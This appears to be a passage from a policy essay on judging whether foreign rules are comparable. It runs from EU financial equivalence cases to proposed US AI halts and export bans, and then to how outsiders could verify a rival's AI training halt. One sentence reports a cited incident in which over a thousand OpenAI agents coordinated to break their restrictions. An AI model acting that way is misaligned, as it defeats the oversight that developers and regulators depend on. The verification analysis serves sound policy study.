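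But in both cases the EU was asking for changes to the rules it was assessing, which it could also have done under a purely technical test. It had less success when it linked recognition of Swiss exchanges to unrelated treaty talks. Switzerland abandoned the talks in May 2021, nearly two years after its exchanges lost recognition.

Critics reply that discretion makes a finding less useful as evidence about foreign rules. Take an invented example in which half of all applicants have comparable rules, and technical assessors approve 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Now suppose that politics decides half of the cases without regard to the rules, and approves half of them:

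chance that an approved system is comparable, technical assessment only = 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10) = 90 percent

chance if politics decides half the cases = (0.45 + 0.25) ÷ (0.45 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 70 percent

Refusals become less informative too. A country that can't count on recognition also has less reason to adopt costly rules to earn it.

The critics are right that the result alone is poor evidence, but the reasoning behind it may still be good evidence. Only two of the 33 introductory paragraphs in the 2017 Swiss decision mention the treaty, and the rest show that Swiss rules passed. The British decisions are more troubling because the Commission accepted a doubtful condition without explaining why, so readers can't tell how much the assessment was influenced by the harm a refusal would cause. Politics does less damage when officials openly use it to decide how to act on a finding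 than when it changes the finding.

### Safeguards

Several safeguards could limit the role of politics, but they would have helped in different ways:

| Safeguard | Swiss exchanges | British clearing houses |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Little help, because Switzerland already met the legal conditions | The Commission would have found it harder to pass over the doubtful condition |
| A technical body makes the finding and politicians decide the consequence | The Commission could still have ended access, but against a published finding that Swiss rules were equivalent | The body could have reported the doubt, and the Commission could still have kept access open |
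| Written reasons, even when recognition expires | The Commission would have had to defend the link to the treaty | The Commission would have had to explain why the doubt didn't matter |
| Fixed notice before withdrawal | Firms would have had longer to prepare | Firms would have had some protection against sudden revocation |

EU law already lets the Commission publish a list of criteria for judging foreign clearing rules, but De Houwer and De Smet reported in 2025 that it had not yet done so. Giving written reasons for decisions would take little effort, and the WTO's Appellate Body criticised the United States for refusing shrimp exporters without them. Advance notice would mainly help businesses plan. In 2018 the Commission extended Switzerland's recognition only eleven days before it was due to expire. A notice period would need an exception for emergencies, such as a collapse in foreign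 supervision.

Separating the equivalence finding from the decision on market access would do the most to preserve the finding's value as evidence. ESMA is an obvious candidate to make the finding because it already assesses individual clearing houses, though its board consists of national regulators whose financial centres compete for business. The EU could then have told Switzerland that its rules were equivalent but that access would depend on the treaty. It could have told Britain that one condition remained in doubt but that access would continue while EU firms reduced their dependence.

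## What AI bills and laws say about comparable rules elsewhere

Lawmakers have begun to write comparability tests for AI, though no official has yet applied one to a foreign country. The test most like the shrimp test is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. Section 4 would also bar exports of AI computing hardware to any country without statutes or regulations "comparable to the laws described in section 3(b)(1)".

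The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and still had no cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). It may never become law, but it shows how much a drafter can leave unsettled by using "comparable" without explaining it.

### An export ban measured against future law

The export ban covers semiconductors and anything that contains integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and data storage. It applies if the buyer would use the hardware in an AI data centre, or otherwise to train or run AI models at scale. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit these exports from the day the bill became law.

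A reader might assume that a country could buy the hardware if it had stopped building data centres too. But section 3(b)(1) doesn't describe the American moratorium. It describes the laws that Congress would have to pass before the moratorium could end:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before companies release them.
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, and government policies must prevent AI from displacing them.
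- New data centres must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and local communities must be able to reject them.

A foreign halt alone would therefore not count. A country that banned all new AI data centres and all large training runs, but had no law on product approval or union jobs, would fail the test even though its halt was stricter than the American one. Another country could pass all the required laws, keep building data centres, and import American chips for them while construction in the United States was still frozen. It could apparently even use those chips to train a dangerous system, because review is required before a product's release but not before its training.

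The standard makes more sense if Sanders mainly wanted to stop companies from moving their data centres abroad to escape American rules. A company would gain little by moving to a country with rules like the ones Congress was going to adopt. But the standard works properly only after Congress has adopted those rules. Until then, Commerce Department officials would have to compare foreign law with a description of American laws that did not exist, and decide whether a country had to match every item in the description or only most.

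The export ban in section 4 also has no end date. A law that met the conditions in section 3 could end the moratorium, but the ban would remain in force unless Congress changed it too.

The U.S. Senate bill requires foreign rules to be "in effect", so a law due to start next year would not count. But the bill doesn't mention enforcement. Under section 4, a government could enact suitable rules, ignore them and argue that it had met the American test. A Commerce official could reply that unenforced rules aren't "comparable", but that word would be the only basis for the objection. Section 609, by contrast, also requires a comparable turtle catch rate, though officials don't measure it.

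The reference to "statutes or regulations" creates the opposite problem. A government that stopped large training runs by giving private orders to a few companies might still fail to qualify as comparable, because it had no published rule.

The bill lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify information about American data centres, but it provides nothing similar for judging foreign rules. The Secretary of Commerce would presumably make the comparison, since that official must impose the ban. Section 4 doesn't require a list of approved countries, specify what evidence officials should use, or give foreign governments a way to apply, be heard or seek review. An American chip company might have to decide for itself whether Norway's labour law was comparable.

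The Commerce Department could fill many of these gaps with regulations, but the State Department's 1996 shrimp guidelines show how badly officials can use that freedom.

### How three states would recognise federal standards

California, New York and Illinois have written more careful tests into their laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These tests apply to US federal rules, not foreign ones. A developer could meet some state duties by following a federal standard that is "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than" the state's own, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

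A designated state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that qualifies. A developer that wants to use it then files a declaration. The state then treats the developer as complying with the matching state duty as long as it follows the federal standard, and breaking that standard violates state law.

| | S. 4214, section 4 | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
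| What can qualify | Foreign statutes or regulations in effect | Federal laws, regulations or guidance | Federal laws, regulations or guidance |
| Test | Comparable | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Duties compared | Product approval, protection of workers and rules for data centres, apparently as a package | Reporting of critical safety incidents | Incident reporting, developers' safety frameworks and independent audits |
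| Who decides | Not stated, though the Secretary of Commerce imposes the ban | A designated state agency | A designated state agency |
| Consequence | AI hardware may be exported | Developer may follow the federal standard instead | Developer may follow the federal standard instead |

The state agencies compare one duty at a time, much as the American derivatives regulator does with foreign clearing rules. An official can compare two incident-reporting rules by checking which incidents each covers and how soon a developer must report them. The task in section 4 is much harder, because it requires deciding whether one country's combination of product approval and labour law is comparable to another's.

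If the federal government issued good guidance but never checked whether anyone followed it, any of the three states could still act against a developer that had chosen to rely on it. Even voluntary guidance would become binding on that developer under state law. A state can enforce it because the developer is within its jurisdiction. The United States couldn't prosecute a Chinese laboratory for breaking a Chinese halt, so a clause about foreign rules has to include a test of whether the foreign government enforces them.

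The state provisions remain largely theoretical because, as of September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law for them to recognise. They also help protect state laws. Morrison Foerster point out that judges have less reason to hold that a future federal law implicitly displaces a state's own law if the state already accepts equivalent federal rules. A rival country judging another's AI halt would not have this reason to accept it as comparable.

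### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that would halt AI development itself. They had not yet released the text. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had established safety rules.

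The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' announcement of 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also covered systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever their general abilities.

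The change matters for comparability because it would exempt a system that only equals humans. If a rival banned everything covered by the first definition and the United States banned everything covered by the second, both governments could truthfully say they had banned superintelligence, but their bans would cover different systems. Neither definition includes a number that an official could check from abroad.

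The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

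That annual adjustment makes sense domestically but would complicate any comparison with a foreign limit. Suppose a rival also bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the American secretary then lowers the threshold to 10²⁴. The rival's law hasn't changed, but it now permits runs up to ten times the American limit. A comparability clause would have to specify which year's threshold the rival must meet and how long it has to catch up.

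The sponsors would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and that regulators could inspect their systems and premises and question their employees. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters.

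These powers would make it relatively easy for American officials to verify the American halt. They would also make it harder for a rival's system to count as comparable, because a system with the same limit but no domestic licensing or inspections would be much weaker. An American official would have to decide whether the rival needed to match only the limit or also the means of enforcing it.

The sponsors propose a policy toward other countries but no test of those countries' rules. The United States would pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, suggests that the policy might lead to restrictions on countries that keep developing such systems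 outside an international framework. The sponsors' summary doesn't explain how officials would identify those countries, and it doesn't make the American ban or pause depend on what other countries do.

The Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were both still in committee in November 2026. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass. Democrats then won both chambers in the 3 November elections, according to HK01, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, another of the bill's original sponsors, called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda.

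The new majority improves the bill's chances of getting a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. President Trump could then veto it, and he has shown no sign of supporting it. The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

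### Acting first or waiting for others

Sanders and Casar would halt American development without waiting for China. In their first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they argue that American companies are themselves a danger. They cite an incident in July in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents coordinated to break the restrictions on them, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also argue that the law would only hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their past promises to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards.

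Some people in the industry reply that a mandatory pause at home should wait for an international agreement. Casar answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. That is a good argument for mandatory rules, but it doesn't address the fear that a rival will carry on. Food companies have to obey safety rules whatever China does, yet few people think stricter food safety could make a country lose a war.

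Whether acting first makes sense depends largely on where the danger comes from. As an invented example, suppose that American development carries a 10 percent chance of a worldwide catastrophe and a rival's development carries an independent 5 percent chance:

chance of catastrophe if both continue = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent

chance if only the United States halts = 5 percent

On these numbers, the United States should halt first unless that would push the rival's own risk above 14.5 percent, for example because American engineers moved there. But the calculation covers only accidents that harm everybody, not what the rival might do with a powerful system it managed to control. Someone who fears that more than an accident will still want the rival to halt too.

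The findings of S. 4214 quote industry leaders in support of slowing down, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the bill, both men made their support conditional on other countries doing the same, but the bill's moratorium contains no such condition.

The campaign group ControlAI takes a position between the two. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as computing power and AI systems already in use. They think a country can safely ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. But precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses, so a country that gave them up would be weaker if its rivals didn't follow.

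Leahy and Alfour therefore want limits on precursors to bind only once a critical mass of countries has joined an agreement, with strict mutual verification. They oppose an American ban on new data centres, which they call unilateral disarmament, and doubt it would work because companies could build abroad or use their existing data centres more efficiently. By their figures, developing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000, and training an equivalent now costs about $73. Cheaper hardware probably explains part of the fall, but a ban on new data centres wouldn't limit what companies can train in the ones they already have.

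On this view a ban on superintelligence needs no comparability finding, but a limit on computing power can't bind anyone until someone determines that enough countries have joined, and perhaps that they are complying. The definition of "enough" would be critical. In a hypothetical case, one country has 50 percent of the world's AI chips, a second has 30 percent and ten others have 2 percent each. If the agreement took effect when any ten countries had joined, it could start with only a fifth of the chips covered. If it required countries with 75 percent of the chips, it could not start without both of the largest.

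ControlAI's distinction is appealing but will be hard to maintain. Regulators can't reliably tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a serious ban needs to stop some runs that turn out to be harmless. The easiest way to do that is to limit computing power, as the temporary pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. ControlAI's reasoning implies that such a limit should wait for an agreement with other countries. A government that accepted this reasoning could ban superintelligence immediately but would have difficulty enforcing the ban until the agreement took effect.

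### Whether trade law would constrain the export ban

An export ban like the one in S. 4214 restricts trade, unlike a halt that applies only to a government's own developers, and it would almost certainly breach the GATT unless an exception applied. Article XI prohibits export bans. Article XIII prohibits a member from banning exports of a product to one member unless it similarly bans them to all others, but section 4 of the bill would exempt countries with comparable laws.

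The United States could first try Article XX. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, which might include a ban that kept dangerous AI from being built. The rest of the comparability standard fits Article XX poorly. For example, the article mentions labour only in connection with goods made by prisoners, so the United States would struggle to justify requiring a country to guarantee union jobs in its data centres before it could buy chips.

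The ban would also be hard to justify under the chapeau, the article's opening words, for much the same reasons as the first shrimp guidelines. Section 4 gives exporters no procedure, and it would penalise countries for lacking laws that Congress had not passed. A smaller inequality is that an American company could apparently replace a broken chip in an existing data centre, because the moratorium covers only construction and upgrading, but a company in a country without comparable laws couldn't import the replacement.

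Article XXI, the security exception, is more promising. Two of the situations it covers are relevant to chips: trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and action taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

The United States has long maintained that each country alone decides whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a dispute about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods, the panel held that it could determine for itself whether an emergency existed. It gave countries wide freedom to define their security interests, but required them to do so in good faith and to show that their measures had at least a plausible connection with those interests. Russia met that standard. In 2022 other panels rejected the security defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they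 found no emergency of the kind the exception requires.

Under the panels' approach, the United States could probably defend a refusal to sell advanced chips to a military rival. Section 4 as a whole would be much harder to defend, because the ban would apply equally to allies and to countries that had only let data centres raise electricity bills. Household bills in Portugal have no plausible connection to American security. The exemption for countries with comparable laws would weaken the defence further, since a rival could pass those laws and then buy chips for its army.

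A ban aimed at countries that allow dangerous training runs would have a better chance. The certifying state could argue that such a run endangers its own people wherever it takes place. The state would still have to show an emergency or a link to military supply, and it is uncertain whether a race to build superintelligence would count as an emergency before anything had gone wrong. A record of applying the same limit to its own companies would help show good faith.

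In practice, trade law might not decide the matter. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security. Even if a panel ruled against it, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, as it did after losing the steel cases. A more immediate restraint is that a country denied chips might withhold something American companies need. Trade law can still guide drafters, because a clause that could survive a panel would also be easier to justify to the allies whose cooperation the export ban requires.

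### What a usable clause has to settle

The model wording below is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It is written for a country that has halted AI development above a certain amount of training compute and wants to consider a rival's conduct when deciding whether to continue the halt. "The Agency" is a technical body in the certifying country.

1. **The test.** S. 4214 refers to laws that don't exist yet. A clause should point to a limit already in force and fix its date. A test of effect also allows for a rival that halts without passing a statute.

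   *Illustration: "A foreign halt is comparable if it prevents the training of any AI system above the limit that this Act imposes on the date of the finding, whatever legal form the foreign halt takes."*

2. **The unit.** Recognising individual companies would be dangerous, because a government could halt its best-known developers and continue in a military laboratory. Training in rented data centres abroad should count too.

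   *Illustration: "A finding covers the whole of the other state, including its armed forces, and any training that its government or companies carry out elsewhere."*

3. **The decider.** The financial cases show the value of separating the finding from its political use. A president may have good reasons to continue a halt when the rival's is doubtful, but should not have to pretend that the doubt has gone.

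   *Illustration: "The Agency alone decides whether a foreign halt is comparable. The President decides what action to take in response and may not alter the finding."*

4. **The evidence.** The clause should admit evidence from any source, since the rival may refuse inspections. It should also make officials estimate what each source could have missed.

   *Illustration: "The Agency may use evidence from any source. For each main source, it must estimate the chance that the source would have revealed a prohibited training run. It may not base a finding on the other state's assurances alone."*

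5. **The default when evidence is missing.** American seafood rules now refuse a country that supplies no application. An equally strict rule for an AI halt could restart a race because of a temporary gap in the evidence, while an indefinite benefit of the doubt would let a rival hide. A short grace period limits both dangers, provided it applies only to a rival that has already met the test.

   *Illustration: "If the Agency cannot reach a conclusion, it must not make a first finding. An existing finding remains in force for 90 days while the Agency seeks an explanation from the other state, and then lapses unless the Agency confirms it."*

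6. **The term.** AI changes much faster than fishing gear or privacy law, so the six years that the EU gave Britain would be far too long. An expiry date is useful only if officials have to look at the evidence again before it arrives.

   *Illustration: "A finding lasts for 12 months. The Agency must complete a new assessment at least 60 days before it expires, and must withdraw the finding earlier if the evidence no longer supports it."*

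7. **The reasons.** Switzerland lost its recognition through an expiry date, without any finding that its rules had become worse. Officials should have to explain a lapse as fully as a refusal. Some evidence will be secret, so somebody outside the Agency needs to see what the public can't.

   *Illustration: "The Agency must publish its reasons whenever it makes, refuses, renews or withdraws a finding or lets one lapse. It must give any secret evidence to the legislature's intelligence committees. Except in an emergency, it must let the other state respond before it refuses or withdraws a finding."*

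## How to judge a rival's AI halt from outside

An agency judging a rival's AI halt would have to find out whether the rival has a rule against training AI systems above the limit, whether it enforces the rule, and whether the training has stopped. A government can pass a law and ignore it, or stop the training by private order without passing a law, so the agency can't infer one answer from another.

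The certifying state cares most about whether training has stopped. The rival's law and its enforcement still matter because they help predict whether the halt will last. A rival that has stopped only because it is short of chips could start again as soon as it gets more.

### The law and its enforcement

If the rival publishes its law, officials can read it, and they need to check whether it covers the armed forces and what it counts as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed template. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours a long halt. The draft counts both the long first run that creates a model and later fine-tuning as training. Under a law that counted only the first run, a company could lawfully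 keep improving an old model.

Enforcement is harder to judge. A prosecution shows that the government acted against a violation, but it could prosecute a small company and leave a military laboratory alone. A lack of prosecutions could mean that everyone obeys the rule or that nobody checks for violations.

Outsiders can sometimes use aerial and satellite images to check whether a rule is being followed. In 2024 the AI company xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This check worked because outsiders knew the permitted number and local people could complain.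 A certifying state might have neither advantage in a closed country.

### What satellites show

A large AI data centre is easy to recognise once analysts know where it is. They can identify its electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, and estimate its power use by counting the cooling units. For the Colossus data centre, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

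Satellite images are best at showing construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its press release would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

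The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Even large data centres can look so much like other buildings that analysts can't find them without a lead. Ordinary images don't show chips.

The research organisation Epoch AI was tracking 75 data centre sites in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026, according to its *AI Data Centers*. In November it published a report on a Huawei data centre in China, so outsiders can study at least some Chinese sites. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. Epoch also can't always tell which company is using a data centre, even when it understands the building well.

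That gap is serious because a halt on training may let companies keep running their existing models, possibly in the same buildings and on the same chips they once used for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may distinguish development from ordinary use. Measurements detailed enough for this would probably require the rival's cooperation.

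With satellites, a certifying state could therefore check a ban on building AI data centres, like the moratorium in S. 4214, much more easily than a ban on training inside existing ones. If the rival switched off its large data centres altogether, outsiders might notice that the buildings had stopped giving off heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists still treats its use on data centres as a subject for future research.

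### Chips, publications and people

Trade records can show how many chips a rival has, often without its consent, because foreign companies hold many of the records. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. If a country has very few chips, these records might be enough to support a finding that it poses no threat, like the finding for cold-water shrimp fleets.

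If a country has many chips, the records can miss a large number of them. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought chips with the computing power of 100,000 to a million Nvidia H100s into China. China also has a growing chip industry, whose records foreigners can't simply request.

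New models and research papers can reveal a breach, but their absence doesn't prove compliance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. The same clue would be useless during an AI halt, because researchers who obeyed the halt would stop publishing too. Nor would a sudden improvement in a rival's AI prove a breach. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting an old model might greatly improve its performance without any training.

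People may be the best source of information. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A foreign intelligence service could follow many of their careers. For checks on another country, Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more, but whistleblowers as very useful even for a cluster of 16 chips.

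The chance that somebody speaks up depends on how many people know and how willing each is to talk:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If each person on a secret project had, hypothetically, a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people about 10 percent. The chances would probably be lower in a closed state that chooses its staff for loyalty and threatens their families. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives, which a certifying state could also do without the rival's agreement.

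Researchers have done more to list these methods than to measure how well they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check limits on AI research, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that public information gives little idea of the smallest hidden site that intelligence agencies could find.

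### How large a secret training run would be

The size of a training run determines how many chips it needs:

chips = training compute ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in AI. Training might use 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations that lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would need:

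10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, the chips and their supporting equipment would draw 45 megawatts (MW). The chip itself accounts for half of the 1.4 kW, and servers, networking and cooling account for the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW per chip.

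Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026), Google's data centre in Omaha has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s, and its computing equipment uses 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. These figures seem to exclude cooling, so the whole site would draw somewhat more.

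| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power at 1.4 kW each | Power at Omaha's 2026 rate | Power at Omaha's projected 2028 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 MW | 38 MW | 14 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 3.8 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.38 MW | 0.14 MW |

Outsiders might notice a site big enough for the largest of these runs. At 45 MW, it is just below the range that suits satellite images. But according to a 2023 estimate, only about 500 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, so an intelligence agency could examine them one by one. By 2028 the same run might need a site just over 10 MW. A run of 10²⁴ operations already needs only as much power as about 640 American homes, so neither satellites nor electricity records are likely to reveal it.

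The calculation also shows that the chip records provide only a weak limit. A million H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, thirty times as many as the largest run in the table. The unaccounted-for chips are unlikely to all be in one country, and many may be slower than an H100, but even a tenth of that capacity would be enough for three such runs.

Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year:

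compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 3^t

A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. Even without better chips, training it after four years would require about 400 chips instead of 32,000, and less than 0.6 MW of power instead of 45 MW. Satellites might find the larger site but would almost certainly miss the smaller one. A fixed limit on compute would also permit more capable systems every year.

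Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same estimate. A certifying state would therefore want the rival to halt research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. But some of that research needs only a few people and ordinary computers, so outsiders would find it even harder to detect.

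### The draft treaty and its limits

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A developer would need approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and nobody could use more than 10²³ to retrain a model that predated the treaty. The ban would cover a run the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

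The limit they consider prudent is therefore far below anything outsiders could expect to see. Their time estimates for clusters of different sizes show this. The estimates assume more favourable conditions than the 90-day calculation, with each chip doing about two and a half times as much useful work.

| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Power at 1.4 kW each | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard the cluster is to find |
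|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

*How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about sites that a rival deliberately hides. It concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

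The treaty therefore relies on giving inspectors access. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. They would also track new chips from the factory. If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

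This last power is limited because the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The Council's first two members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on whatever it could infer from the veto.

Scher and colleagues want physical access because they think current chips can't reliably report their location or activity. They cite an estimate that secure remote monitoring of chips would take two to five years to develop, assuming a government that would cheat only if it expected to escape detection. They also doubt that either power would believe the other's voluntary list of chips. Without physical access, the certifying state would lose most of its ability to find small clusters and to tell what a known data centre is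 doing.

An article on the military-affairs website War on the Rocks argues, however, that every extra measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets, while every attempt to protect the secrets leaves some doubt. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then use the doubt to demand still more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* rejects some sceptics' conclusion that a slowdown must wait for monitoring technology that protects secrets and resists tampering, which may take years to develop. If algorithms keep improving, waiting will make verification harder, because the sites that inspectors need to find will keep shrinking.

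Members of the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states that stayed out. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

The draft contains no procedure for recognising a non-member that has an equally strict halt. The closest it comes is its treatment of Taiwan, which is not a party to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons but says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which Taiwan would in effect be recognised for following the rules without signing the agreement, but only if it let inspectors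 in.

A comparability clause that accepted outside evidence would be more generous to a rival that halted but refused to sign anything. It would also weaken the main incentive to join the treaty, because a state could keep its chips and earn recognition without inspections. Such a clause therefore makes most sense while no treaty is available, or for a rival that would never accept inspectors.

### What silence is worth

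Suppose that a certifying state watches its rival for a year and sees nothing suspicious. How much this should reassure officials depends on how likely they were to notice a violation:

chance of compliance after silence = (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × share of violations missed)

All the inputs here are illustrative. Officials initially think there is an 80 percent chance that the rival complies, and a compliant rival sets off a false alarm in 5 percent of years.

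| | If officials catch 60 percent of violations | If officials catch 20 percent of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of compliance after a silent year | 90 percent | 83 percent |
| Chance of compliance after a warning sign | 25 percent | 50 percent |

If monitoring is weak, officials learn almost nothing from a year without warning signs, as with the official letters about secret surveillance that accompanied the EU's adequacy decisions. A warning sign isn't decisive either, because it is as likely to be a false alarm as a real violation. With better monitoring, officials can learn more from both a warning sign and the lack of one.

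The chance of catching a violation depends on how large a run the law allows. A 60 percent chance might be realistic for a run of 10²⁶ operations at a single large site, but even 20 percent could be optimistic for a run of 10²⁴. Nobody has measured either rate against a real attempt at concealment, so officials would have to use a range of estimates and check whether their conclusion holds for all of them.

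Several years in which surveillance finds nothing are better evidence than one. If each year were an independent test, two such years would raise confidence to 96 percent with strong surveillance and 85 percent with weak. The actual gain is smaller, because a site hidden well enough for officials to miss in the first year would probably remain well hidden in the second.

### What satellites could and couldn't verify in the Cold War

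In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited their missile defences, without allowing inspectors on each other's soil. Each side used satellites and other remote sensors to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. This worked fairly well, because missile silos and submarines were large, took a long time to build and had few innocent uses. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

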